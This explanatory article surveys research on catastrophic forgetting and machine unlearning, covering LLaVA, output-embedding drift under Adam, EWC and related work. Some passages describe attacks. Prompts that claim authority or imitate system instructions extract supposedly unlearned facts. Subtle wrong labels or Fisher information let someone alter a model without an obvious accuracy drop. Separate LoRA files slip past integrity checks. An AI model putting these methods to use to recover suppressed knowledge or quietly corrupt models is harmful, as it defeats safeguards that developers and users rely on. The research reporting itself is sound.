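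The choice of wrong label affects overall accuracy more than an adversarial image's distance from the original. The same adversarial images did much more damage with a different wrong label. A weaker method of making adversarial examples, which had to move most images further from the originals, also did little harm. When a tenth of the images were unlearned without other training data, test accuracy was 92.14% with the weaker method and 91.67% with the standard one. The evidence is mixed, though, because the weaker method did three points worse when half the images were unlearned with the other half available.

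Adversarial examples made for other networks provide a further check on the role of the label. An example that fools one network usually fools another of the same design. When it doesn't, its label differs from the second network's answer and the residual is large. In the test that unlearned half the training images without using the other half, accuracy was 89.43% with a network's own adversarial examples and 83.61% with examples made for other networks.

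### Step size and stopping time

AMUN's main comparison shows how much the training settings matter. The task was to unlearn a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, with or without access to the other 90% (the retained data). For every method, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.1 on a separate subset and chose the best, then averaged the results of 27 runs. Ideally, the unlearned network would match one trained from scratch on the retained data, which scored 94.33% on the test set and 94.49% on the removed images.

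| Method | Test accuracy with retained data | Test accuracy without it | Accuracy on the images to unlearn, without retained data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 93.39% | 5.09% | 4.77% |
| Random labels | 92.17% | 94.45% | 100% |
| Boundary shrinking | 93.04% | 94.48% | 100% |
| SalUn | 93.06% | 94.47% | 100% |
| AMUN | 93.45% | 91.67% | 94.28% |

Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step to raise the loss on the images to unlearn. Boundary shrinking leaves those images unaltered but uses a quick adversarial search to choose their wrong labels. SalUn assigns random labels and updates only the weights that matter most for the images to unlearn.

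Without the retained data, gradient ascent reduced the network's accuracy to 5.09%, below the 10% expected from random guessing, because the training lowers the network's score for the true class and never raises it again. Accuracy fell below chance in the VGG-16 experiment for a similar reason. Retained images prevent this because their gradients counteract the damage.

The three methods that use wrong labels had barely changed the network, so they look much safer in the same column. The network still correctly classified every image it was supposed to unlearn. A membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether an image was in the training set, also still did better than chance on those images. The learning-rate search had probably settled on a very small value, because larger ones ruined the network.

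Nearly identical datasets had very different effects within the same paper. In the ablations, original photos with random wrong labels badly damaged a network trained for twenty passes at a starting learning rate of 0.01, but in the table, photos with random labels had almost no effect after ten passes at a rate chosen by the search. The dissertation *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) explains that such methods need small learning rates and early stopping because the photos to unlearn come from the same distribution as the test photos, so a network cannot learn to get them wrong and still get similar ones right.

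Gradient ascent is particularly sensitive to when training stops. Its push on the true class is proportional to the residual of the correct label, which starts close to zero in a well-trained network, so the first steps do very little. As the probability of the true class falls, the steps grow and do damage faster. Training on wrong labels, by contrast, takes its largest steps first and smaller ones as the network comes to fit the labels. This may be why gradient ascent did too much in one case and too little in another. With 10% of the images to unlearn and no retained data, it destroyed the network. With 50%, it left test accuracy at 92.65%, and the network still classified every one of those images correctly.

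### Predicting collapse from the data

The best predictor of collapse is how strongly a dataset's labels contradict the network's current answers on images like those it must still classify. The share of labels that a person would call wrong predicts collapse poorly, because it is 100% for both SEAM's forgetting data and AMUN's adversarial examples. Anyone with the original network can estimate the contradiction before training by running the dataset through it once and averaging the residuals. SEAM's data would average close to 1, AMUN's roughly a half or less, and ordinary, correctly labeled examples close to 0.

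The average describes only the start of training and doesn't account for the learning rate or the number of steps. It also doesn't apply to gradient ascent, which uses correct labels but trains the network away from them. A small group of examples with large residuals can have little effect on the average. In the dataset used to backdoor the VGG-16 network, 5% of the images carried the trigger. A clean network's predictions would differ from the labels on most of these images, but they would add only about 0.05 to the average.

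A low average doesn't guarantee that the network will keep its old abilities either. Small pushes against classes missing from the data can build up, as they probably did in Mai and colleagues' classifiers.

Someone can use the same principle to change a network without an obvious fall in accuracy. AMUN, working without the retained data, cut the network's accuracy on 5,000 chosen images from 100% to about 94%. Test accuracy was less than three points lower than with the methods that had left the network almost unchanged.

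## Language and vision-language models fine-tuned on narrow data

A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so a narrow dataset leaves most of them unused. Fine-tuning lowered the scores of classes missing from the new data in Mai and colleagues' image classifiers. Language models show a similar pattern, and researchers can often restore abilities they seem to have lost.

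### LLaVA in 2023

LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, answers questions about pictures. An image encoder turns a picture into numerical features, a small adapter layer converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. The encoder comes from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and classifies photos well by itself.

In *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether LLaVA could classify images as well as its own vision encoder. They showed it images from four standard datasets, listed the possible classes and prompted it to name one. They then used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each answer matched the label. They also fine-tuned LLaVA on one dataset at a time and repeated the test on all four.

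| Model | Digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImagenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder alone | 77.4% | 95.4% | 76.0% | 78.9% |
| LLaVA before fine-tuning | 57.0% | 56.7% | 34.5% | 14.1% |
| After three passes through the digits | 99.7% | 7.0% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| After three passes through CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 94.6% | 3.1% | 17.9% |

CIFAR-100 and miniImagenet each contain photos in 100 classes. The experiments in the last two rows used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights in the language model and leaves the original weights unchanged.

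Zhai and colleagues count the gap between the encoder and LLaVA as forgetting, but the encoder's weights never changed. The gap shows how poorly the language model used the encoder's features. The drops after fine-tuning are better evidence of forgetting because they are measured within the same model.

LLaVA's wrong answers used labels from the fine-tuning data, though the model could still roughly identify what was in the pictures. After training on digits, it responded to a photo of an airplane with "The airplane is 8." After training on CIFAR-10, which has a single class for dogs, it labeled 98% of Tibetan mastiffs and 95% of French bulldogs "dog", and most aircraft carriers "ship".

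The measured amount of forgetting can therefore depend heavily on the scoring method. GPT-3.5 marked "The airplane is 8" as wrong. Zhai and colleagues also tried an automatic scorer that picks the class name closest in meaning to the answer, which would accept that sentence as "airplane". Training on digits cut LLaVA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57% to 7% when scored by GPT-3.5, and from 68% to 62% when scored automatically. But after training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was very low with either scorer.

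Because LLaVA answers in free text, it can also score below chance, even close to zero, by naming things that are not on the list.

Fine-tuning on one dataset sometimes improved accuracy on another. When Zhai and colleagues trained only the adapter layer on CIFAR-10, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 34.5% to 47.3% after one pass, then fell to 36.2% after three. Training the adapter on digits lowered accuracy on all three photo collections from the first pass on.

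These results come from older models, but newer vision-language models can still lose the ability to interpret images, at least when someone deliberately retrains them to forget. 王 (2026), in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, describes work by a team at Hefei University of Technology on removing private facts from two newer models, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. After one existing method was applied, a model that was asked where a person lived just repeated a single word. It gave the same word when asked for the person's hair colour, which was visible in the photo. This model would have scored well on a test that only counted leaked secrets.

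### The output embeddings of unused tokens

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced much of the forgetting in language models to their last layer. This layer holds a row of weights, called an output embedding, for each token. The model multiplies this row by its final hidden activations to get the token's score.

A token that never appears in the new data only ever gets pushed down, in proportion to its probability. The pushes are tiny, because a model reading Korean gives most English words a negligible probability, and plain gradient descent would barely move their rows. But most developers train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight:

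change in weight = −learning rate × average gradient / (typical gradient size + ε)

If a weight's gradient always points the same way, its average and its typical size are about equal. The fraction is then close to 1, and the weight moves by nearly the full learning rate even when the gradient is very small. Adam adds the constant ε, normally 0.00000001, to the denominator to prevent division by zero. For a gradient that stays at 0.00000005, the fraction is 5/(5 + 1), or about 0.83, so Adam still moves the weight by about 83% of the learning rate.

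To test whether these steps cause forgetting, Han and colleagues trained six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of Korean text. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English text and computer code. They then repeated the training many times, each time freezing one group of weights at its original values. If the loss rose less, the frozen group had contributed to the forgetting.

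In five of the six models, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest typical gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting, and the models still learned Korean equally well. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network, between the first and last layers, prevented 0.4% to 12.3%. Freezing input embeddings, the rows a model looks up when it reads a token, made almost no difference in the models that store them separately from the output embeddings. Each row changes only when its token appears, so the rows of unused tokens mostly stay the same anyway. The sixth model, Pythia-160M, collapsed at its usual learning rate, and freezing did not prevent the collapse. At a lower rate, freezing the output weights prevented 69% of its forgetting.

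The body of the model contributes to forgetting too, although the paper's subtitle mentions only the output embeddings. Freezing the body weights with the largest gradients prevented 26% to 57% of the forgetting in the five stable models, and in three of them it prevented more than freezing the output weights did. It also reduced what the models learned about Korean by 1% to 41%. The output weights stand out because freezing them did not reduce this learning.

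Han and colleagues applied this with a one-line change to the optimiser, raising ε to 0.0001 for the output layer only. For a gradient of 0.00000005, the fraction drops from 0.83 to about 0.0005, so the rows of unused tokens hardly move. Tokens that appear often in the new text have larger gradients, and their rows keep more of their normal step.

| Model (parameters) | Forgetting with normal ε | Forgetting with larger ε | Forgetting prevented |
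|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (160 million) | 1.448 | 0.388 | 73.2% |
| Pythia (410 million) | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% |
| Pythia (1.4 billion) | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 (1 billion) | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% |
| Pythia (6.9 billion) | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% |
| Pythia (12 billion) | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% |

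A rise in loss of 0.629 means the probability of the correct token fell, on average, to about 53% of its earlier value. With the larger ε, the probability fell only to about 82%.

Han and colleagues' range of 39.4% to 67.9% excludes the smallest model because they had to train it at a lower learning rate. At its usual rate, the larger ε made it forget 22% more. Results for the 410-million-parameter model also varied widely. Over six runs instead of three, its average fell to 32.7%, and it learned 7% less.

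Loss can rise without any change in a model's answers, so Han and colleagues also gave the 6.9-billion-parameter model five standard tests after training it on mathematical text with 1% replay. Average accuracy fell from 65.9% to 62.7% with the normal ε and to 65.4% with a larger ε.

The output layer also helps explain why LoRA is known for protecting old abilities, since LoRA normally leaves that layer frozen. When Han and colleagues let the layer change in Qwen2.5-0.5B, forgetting rose 23-fold, from 0.121 to 2.820. Raising ε removed 91% of that.

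Counting tokens in the new data gives a rough estimate of forgetting before training starts. Han and colleagues sampled old text and measured the share of correct next tokens that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the Pythia models, the share was 63% with Korean, 56% with code and 34% with mathematics. Forgetting in the 1.4-billion-parameter model followed the same order, at 0.512, 0.083 and 0.056, although a higher learning rate probably widened the gap between Korean and the rest. The count ranks datasets for one model but does not reliably predict which of two models will forget more.

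A short trial run can give a more precise forecast. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicted a fine-tuned model's score on a general-knowledge test from features of the dataset and the first 100 training steps. In 370 new runs, 95.1% of the predictions were within three points of the true score. With such a forecast, an owner could tell whether a model had lost more general knowledge than its official fine-tuning would explain.

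### Attention heads and middle layers

*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) locates the damage elsewhere. It reports that attention heads in early layers became less focused when selecting which earlier tokens the model draws on, and that the internal representations in middle layers changed a great deal. The weights that changed most were in the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately.

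Most of this evidence measures how far something moved, which does not show that the movement did any harm. The paper also reports a causal test, in which replacing the fine-tuned model's activations with those saved from the original model restored some of the lost performance. But activations in a middle layer depend on all the earlier layers, so restoring them also undoes the effects of changes in those layers and cannot show which weights caused the loss. The paper's figures also need caution because it reports fine-tuning closed models such as Claude Mythos 5, which outsiders normally cannot do.

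*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for attention's role. It traces a sudden loss of old facts in a small language model to a shift produced mostly by the attention weights that carry content from one token to another. The weights that determine where the model attends contributed little.

This is compatible with the output-embedding account because the training data differed. Korean text leaves most English tokens unused for millions of steps, while Palit and colleagues taught their model short new facts in a familiar format. Han and colleagues found that where forgetting occurs depends on the data, even within the same models. When they fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of English instructions, freezing the feed-forward blocks prevented 28% to 45% of the forgetting, and raising ε on the output layer prevented at most 15%. When they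 used a Korean version of the instructions, raising ε prevented 30% to 43%.

Attention may still matter in the Korean case. Freezing the attention weights prevented 43% of the forgetting in one model and 30% in another, and barely reduced learning. Han and colleagues leave open whether attention independently causes some of the forgetting. Freezing a large group of weights also affects later layers, so the percentages for different groups overlap and can add up to more than 100%.

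### GPT-4o trained on wrong answers

The Korean text and the new facts were correct or at least harmless. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets in which some of the answers were wrong. Each dataset had 6,000 examples from one field, and the model went through it once in batches of four, or 1,500 updates. Another language model then graded its answers to 100 new questions from the same field. With obviously wrong training answers, the number graded acceptable or better was as follows:

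| Wrong training answers | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 96 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 92 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 50% | 86 | 89 | 91 | 92 |
| 75% | 69 | 41 | 43 | 59 |
| 90% | 49 | 15 | 22 | 10 |

Some of these tests are missing up to four grades, so small differences mean little. The paper's tables show almost no loss in performance when 10% to 25% of the data is wrong, and a sharp fall between 50% and 75%. This contradicts the abstract, according to which even 10% to 25% wrong data "dramatically degrade" performance.

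A likely reason is that Ouyang and colleagues always used the model's most probable answer. If half the training answers are wrong in different ways, the correct answer can remain the most probable one even after its probability has fallen a lot. Accuracy drops quickly once wrong answers become more probable than the correct one.

With 10% wrong data, however, the number of answers given the top grade, "excellent", fell from 89 to 16 in finance and from 78 to 9 in law. Ouyang and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on entirely correct data for comparison, so the wrong examples may not have caused the drop. The training answers may simply have taught GPT-4o a plainer style.

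When errors made up 75% of the data, subtle ones did less damage than obvious ones. About 94% of the graded finance answers were still acceptable after training on subtle errors, compared with about 42% after training on obvious ones. Health and law showed the same pattern. This fits the role of the residual, since a model probably gives a subtle error a higher probability than an obvious one. When errors made up 90% of the data, the advantage shrank, and in health it disappeared. Someone who wanted to corrupt a model without a noticeable drop in accuracy would do better with subtle errors than with obvious ones.

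### Erased or out of reach?

A model that gives the wrong answer may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but fail to use it. Palit and colleagues used invented biographies to distinguish these possibilities. They first trained a small language model on two groups of people, A and B, whose details came from separate lists. For example, group A's home towns came from one half of the cities and group B's from the other half. The researchers then trained the model on new people whose details all came from group B's lists.

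The model quickly stopped recalling facts about group A, before it had learned much about the new people. As it learned the new facts, its recall of group A partly recovered, although those people never reappeared in the training data. Recall then slowly declined again.

The collapse happened because questions about different people share most of their wording. A training step on one new person therefore moves the hidden activations for everyone in the same direction, towards the answers on group B's lists. In a simplified version of the model, the speed of this movement for an old fact is approximately

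−α × average gradient on the new facts

where α measures how much the questions have in common. All the old facts move together, so the differences between them survive, but any answer from group A's lists now loses to one from group B's. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in scores, the collapse vanished and only the slow decline remained. Mai and colleagues' image classifiers recovered in much the same way when the researchers added one constant to the scores of the absent classes.

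Recall came back because the network normalises its activations, rescaling them to a fixed overall size. When a large shared shift takes up most of that size, the details that distinguish one person from another become small. Learning the new people individually requires those details, so training eventually reverses the shift. The slow decline comes instead from small changes specific to each fact, which keep building up and are not reversed.

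Palit and colleagues found the same sequence in OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text, when they taught it random facts about invented people. When they instead taught it which companies made various real products, the old facts did not come back. The type of product is a clue to the type of manufacturer, so the shared shift kept helping and training never reversed it. An accuracy test can therefore give very different results depending on when it is run during fine-tuning and what the new facts have in common.

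### Repair after training

Palit and colleagues also tried repairing OLMo's weights directly. They compared each weight matrix in the body of the network with the original and broke the difference into components, each moving the matrix's output in a single direction. Removing the largest component restored most of the old facts, even after training on real products, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The repair also made the model lose some of the new facts.

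Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, did almost the opposite. Their method, DG-Hard, also splits the change in each weight matrix into components, but it keeps the largest ones and discards the small ones as noise. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the size of the median component.

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two language models on seven tasks each and gave the resulting 14 models nine tests of other abilities. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three. A repair method called DG-Hard recovered 80.9% of the average loss and kept 73.1% of the average gain, along with 97.3% of the accuracy on the fine-tuning task. A much simpler repair, which blends the original and fine-tuned weights, recovered 76.3% of the loss but kept only 55.8% of the gain. So most of the recovery came from moving the weights back towards the original,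 and DG-Hard's main advantage was that it kept more of the gain.

Han and colleagues had far less success when they edited the rows of unused tokens after training, removing different amounts of the direction in which these rows had drifted together. Across three models, the best result reversed only 4.6% of the forgetting, and removing all of this shared drift damaged what the models had learned about Korean. Keeping the shared drift and removing the rest of the rows' movement made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. They conclude that training had also adjusted the rows to compensate for the drift, so editing either part upsets the balance between them.

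The three results concern different kinds of damage. Palit and colleagues repaired a shift in the body of the network that kept the model from recalling a particular set of facts, and Abro and Tahir repaired losses spread over many tests. Han and colleagues edited only the output layer, although training had also changed the layers before it. Their failure shows that the output layer can't be repaired on its own, but the model may still have kept its English.

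Successful repairs are also weak evidence that the fine-tuned model kept its old abilities, because they all use the original weights, which still contain those abilities. The owner could restore every lost ability by reloading the old file. The spontaneous recovery in Palit and colleagues' experiments is stronger evidence, because the new facts could not have taught the model the old ones.

### Deliberate unlearning

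Forgetting was a side effect in all these cases. The goal of machine unlearning is a low score on chosen facts, but here too, a low score may not mean that the model has lost the knowledge.

*AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten, but reworded questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise. Researchers from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested six unlearning methods, four of which change the model's weights, on TOFU, a benchmark built around fictional authors. *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* (何, 2026) reports that prompts designed to extract the facts still succeeded in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts on models treated with these four methods. The rate was 87.5% for a model that had not been through unlearning, so unlearning lowered it by only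 3 to 15 points.

An apparent loss can depend heavily on how a question is asked. Prompts that claimed special authority or imitated system instructions worked best, with an average success rate of 86.6%. Multiple-choice questions worked 45% to 70% of the time. In seven languages other than English, only 33 of 1,116 attempts worked.

Research by Anthropic found that models can retain knowledge after unlearning, and that this can be detected without special prompts. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) describes tests of 23 models that had been trained to forget facts about hacking. When asked to choose between A, B, C and D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer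 before unlearning.

In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state restored some of the right answers. For two of the unlearning methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of right answers that the models ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. That direction resembles the shared shift that hid old facts in Palit and colleagues' models, although developers had trained the unlearned models to get the answers wrong.

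Researchers disagree about what to call this. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) treats knowledge as concealed if a prompt alone can recover it and as erased if recovery takes further training. It classes two common unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, as erasure. But both were among the four methods that the Microsoft and Massachusetts researchers defeated with prompts, so by the same definition those facts were only concealed. Whether knowledge counts as erased can therefore depend on how hard the tester tries to recover it.

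Further training is a more demanding test. In a 2024 experiment, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then asked about others that could not be worked out from the first set. Accuracy on these other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. However, *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of private facts that resurface after fine-tuning, cautions that a model's failure to recall a fact directly proves neither that the fact has been deleted nor that it is still stored intact.

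## Elastic weight consolidation and other ways to hold weights in place

The repairs described so far begin after a model has lost an ability. A trainer can also limit forgetting during fine-tuning by restricting how far the weights move. The best-known way to do this is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. EWC pulls each weight back towards its old value, with a stronger pull on weights that matter more to the old task.

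The method relies on large networks having many weight settings that work equally well, so some setting that suits the new task should lie close to the old one.

### Deriving the penalty

Suppose a network has learned task A, ending with the weights θ*, and now has to learn task B. Ideally it would train on the sum of both losses, but the data for A may be gone. EWC replaces the loss on A with an estimate computed from saved values, so it doesn't need that data.

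At θ*, the slope of the old loss is about zero, so the harm comes from the curvature of the loss:

loss on A at θ ≈ loss on A at θ* + ½ Σ*ij* *H**ij* (θ*i* − θ**i*)(θ*j* − θ**j*)

Each *H**ij* is a second derivative, the rate at which the slope for weight *i* changes as weight *j* moves. A network with a million weights has a trillion of them. EWC keeps only the million in which *i* and *j* are the same weight, and estimates each one with a quantity called the Fisher information, *F**i*. It adds the result to the loss on B:

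total loss = loss on B + (λ/2) Σ*i* *F**i* (θ*i* − θ**i*)²

The number λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues reach the same penalty through Bayes' rule, treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data:

log P(θ | A, B) = log P(B | θ) + log P(θ | A) + constant

The first term on the right is minus the loss on B, and the second contains all the information from A's data about the weights. EWC approximates P(θ | A) with a bell curve centred on θ*, narrow for weights that task A determines precisely and wide for the rest. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, which gives the penalty. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, points out that a strict derivation would multiply *F*ᵢ by the number of examples in A. EWC instead multiplies it by λ, which the trainer tunes.

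### Fisher information

The Fisher information of a weight measures how strongly the network's probabilities respond to a small change in that weight:

*F**i* = average of (∂ log *p*(*y* | *x*) / ∂θ*i*)²

The average runs over inputs *x* from the old task and labels *y* drawn from the network's own probabilities. The average is never negative, requires only first derivatives, and matches the curvature of the loss near a minimum.

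For example, at *w* = 3 and *b* = 0, the classifier with one weight assigns the input +1 to B with probability 0.953. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to *w* is 0.047 for the label B and −0.953 for the label A. The average of their squares, weighted by the probability of each label, is 0.953 × 0.047² + 0.047 × 0.953², or about 0.045, which is exactly the curvature of the loss at that point.

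A common shortcut, the empirical Fisher, uses only the correct label. Here it would give 0.047², or about 0.002, which is twenty times too small. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) notes that the original paper did not specify its calculation but had used the full average. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) says the field's most common calculation is even cruder than the empirical Fisher. Two studies that report results for "EWC" may therefore have used quite different penalties.

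### The algorithm and a worked example

1. Train the network on task A and save the final weights, θ*.
2. Run examples from A through the network and calculate *F**i* for every weight. A sample of the data will do if time is short.
3. Discard the data for A.
4. Train on task B with the total loss. At each step, the penalty adds λ*F**i*(θ*i* − θ**i*) to the gradient, so the pull on a weight grows with its distance from the old value, like the pull of a spring.
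5. Before a third task, calculate the Fisher information for B and add another penalty.

In a simple example, λ = 1 and two weights both start at 0. The loss on the new task, ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)², has a curvature of 1 in each weight and is lowest when both weights have moved by 1. With the penalty, the total loss is lowest when each weight has moved by 1/(1 + Fᵢ).

| Weight | Fisher information | Movement | Estimated rise in old loss |
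|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.09 | 0.041 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.041 |

Without the penalty, both weights would move by 1, and the old loss would rise by an estimated 5.05. With the penalty, the old loss rises by only 0.08, and the new loss still falls from 1 to 0.42. A penalty that held both weights equally would have to limit each to a movement of 0.13 to keep the rise at 0.08, and the new loss would then fall only to 0.76.

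An attacker who has the weights and some ordinary examples can also calculate the Fisher information and use it to change the model with less loss of accuracy.

### Shuffled digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task they chose one random rearrangement of the pixels and applied it to every image. The tasks were equally hard for the network, but each needed a different solution. For a comparison over three tasks, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units for twenty passes through each task.

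With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second, and forgot more during the third. An equal penalty on every weight reduced the forgetting a good deal, but the network then couldn't learn the second task properly. With EWC it learned the new tasks and kept the old ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues plot these results without stating the accuracies.

On a longer series of tasks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared EWC with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and stopped the dropout runs early when the average error on all tasks so far began to rise. Even so, dropout did not work well over a large number of tasks, whereas EWC's error rate grew only modestly. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) ran a replication with shuffled and rotated digits, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic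 forgetting in neural networks*. EWC again led to significantly less forgetting than ordinary training, and was slightly less efficient at learning new tasks.

In the second, harder test, a single network learned ten Atari video games in turn, chosen from 19 that a similar network could play at human level when trained on only one. Each game contributed a score between 0 for random play and 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. Kirkpatrick and colleagues set λ to 400 and averaged the results over ten sets of games, with four runs of each set.

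Without EWC, the total score stayed below 1 because the network never managed more than one game at a time. With EWC, it learned several games but still scored lower in total than ten separate networks. Other parts of the setup also helped. The network returned to the same games repeatedly, kept a few weights specific to each game, and had a module that identified the current game. Telling the network which game it was playing, instead of having the module infer it, improved the score only modestly.

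### Where the penalty fails

The estimate is reliable only near the old weights. In the one-weight classifier, suppose the old task is to label +1 as B, and *w* moves from 3 to −3 while *b* stays fixed. With λ = 1, the penalty estimates that the old loss rises by 0.81, but it actually rises by 3.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related error in a network trained on one game, Breakout, by adding random noise to its weights and measuring the score. Noise that mostly spared weights with high Fisher information did less harm than noise spread evenly, so Fisher information does pick out important weights. But when they confined the noise to changes that should have had no effect according to the Fisher information, it did as much harm as the noise that mostly spared high-Fisher weights. EWC therefore leaves some weights free to change even though changing them lowers the score.

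Penalties also accumulate across tasks. If ten earlier tasks each gave the second weight in the worked example a Fisher information of 0.1, and all ten penalties were centered on the same value, the total would be 1 and the weight would move by 0.5 instead of 0.91. *SLE-FNO* (2026), a study of networks that simulate physical systems, warns that large penalties slow later learning for this reason. *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning* reports the opposite problem, that old tasks became harder to retain as their number grew.

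In the journal version of their paper, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) analysed a simple network with 1,000 weights that learned random patterns one after another. EWC retained more patterns than plain gradient descent as the network filled up, at around one pattern per weight, but did worse beyond that point. EWC's effective learning rate falls with every pattern, so late patterns probably barely change the weights.

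Huszár found an error in how the penalties add up from the third task on. Suppose task A would set a weight to 0 and task B would set it to 1, both with a Fisher information of 1. Training on B with the penalty for A leaves the weight at 0.5, which is the right compromise. Before task C, the original method adds a penalty centred on 0.5 to the one centred on 0, and together they pull the weight towards 0.25 because task A is counted twice. Huszár corrects this by keeping one penalty, centred on the latest weights, with the Fisher information of all earlier tasks added together. The bias may not show in experiments, because a trainer who tunes λ separately for each task can offset it by accident.

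EWC has a different problem when a network must tell new classes from old ones. The network might learn to separate cats from dogs, then chickens from ducks, and then have to choose among all four. The constants in the chicken and duck scores played no part in the first task, so they have no Fisher information and can rise freely. The network may then label a cat photo "chicken", the same kind of failure that Mai and colleagues saw after ordinary fine-tuning.

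If the network were given a label showing that the photo came from the first task, it could ignore the chicken and duck scores. *Three types of incremental learning* notes that with such a label a trainer could even use a separate network for each task and avoid forgetting altogether. Without the label, the network has to identify the task as well as solve it, according to *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization*. Neither of the 2016 experiments tested this, because the shuffled digits had the same ten answers in every task and the Atari network had its own module for recognising games. A review of environmental monitoring, *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring*, cites a broad comparison in which methods of this kind broke down as tasks became less compatible.

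### What other methods hold fixed

| Method | What stays close to the original | What the trainer must save |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance penalty | Every weight, equally | The old weights |
| EWC | Each weight, according to its Fisher information | The old weights and the Fisher information |
| Learning without Forgetting | The old model's outputs on the new inputs | Those outputs |
| LoRA | The original weight matrices, apart from a low-rank addition | The old weights |
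| Small learning rate | No particular quantity, but every step is short | Nothing |

Learning without Forgetting, a method by Li and Hoiem, lets the weights move as long as the old answers stay roughly the same. *Lifelong nnU-Net*, a framework for medical images, describes the method in three stages. The trainer first runs the new images through the old model and records its outputs, then adds an output layer for the new task and trains only that layer. Finally, the trainer updates the whole network, using the recorded outputs as targets for the old output layer. If the old model gave a new image probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, the old output layer should still give roughly those after training.

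This requires no old data, but it checks the old answers only on new inputs. A bird classifier's outputs on X-rays would reveal little about how it recognises birds. (The other remedy, mixing old data into the new, avoids this problem.)

LoRA replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA* and trains only *B* and *A*, two long, thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, they contain 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many as *W*. This limits the kinds of change training can make to *W*, but not their size. The title of a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, sums up the usual view. LoRA doesn't always prevent forgetting, as LLaVA's losses showed, and Han and colleagues traced part of its protection to the frozen output layer.

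Developers often distribute the added weights as a separate file. The original file's digest then still matches even though the model behaves differently, so an integrity check has to cover every file the system loads.

The simplest constraint is a small learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) reports experiments in which four language models of about a billion parameters each were fine-tuned at different rates. The models were compared at the same training loss, so each had fitted the new data equally well. Those trained at higher rates had forgotten more, and their internal representations had rotated further from the original.

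Rofin and colleagues explain this by looking at single steps. Doubling the length of a step roughly doubles the change in the representations but less than doubles the fall in the loss, so large steps cause more drift for the same progress. Models also forgot more when fine-tuned if their developers had lowered the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and these models were more sensitive to small changes in their weights. In one 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting jumped just as the learning rate began to fall. The study measured loss on the training data, so its results don't show how well each model would do on new examples of the task.

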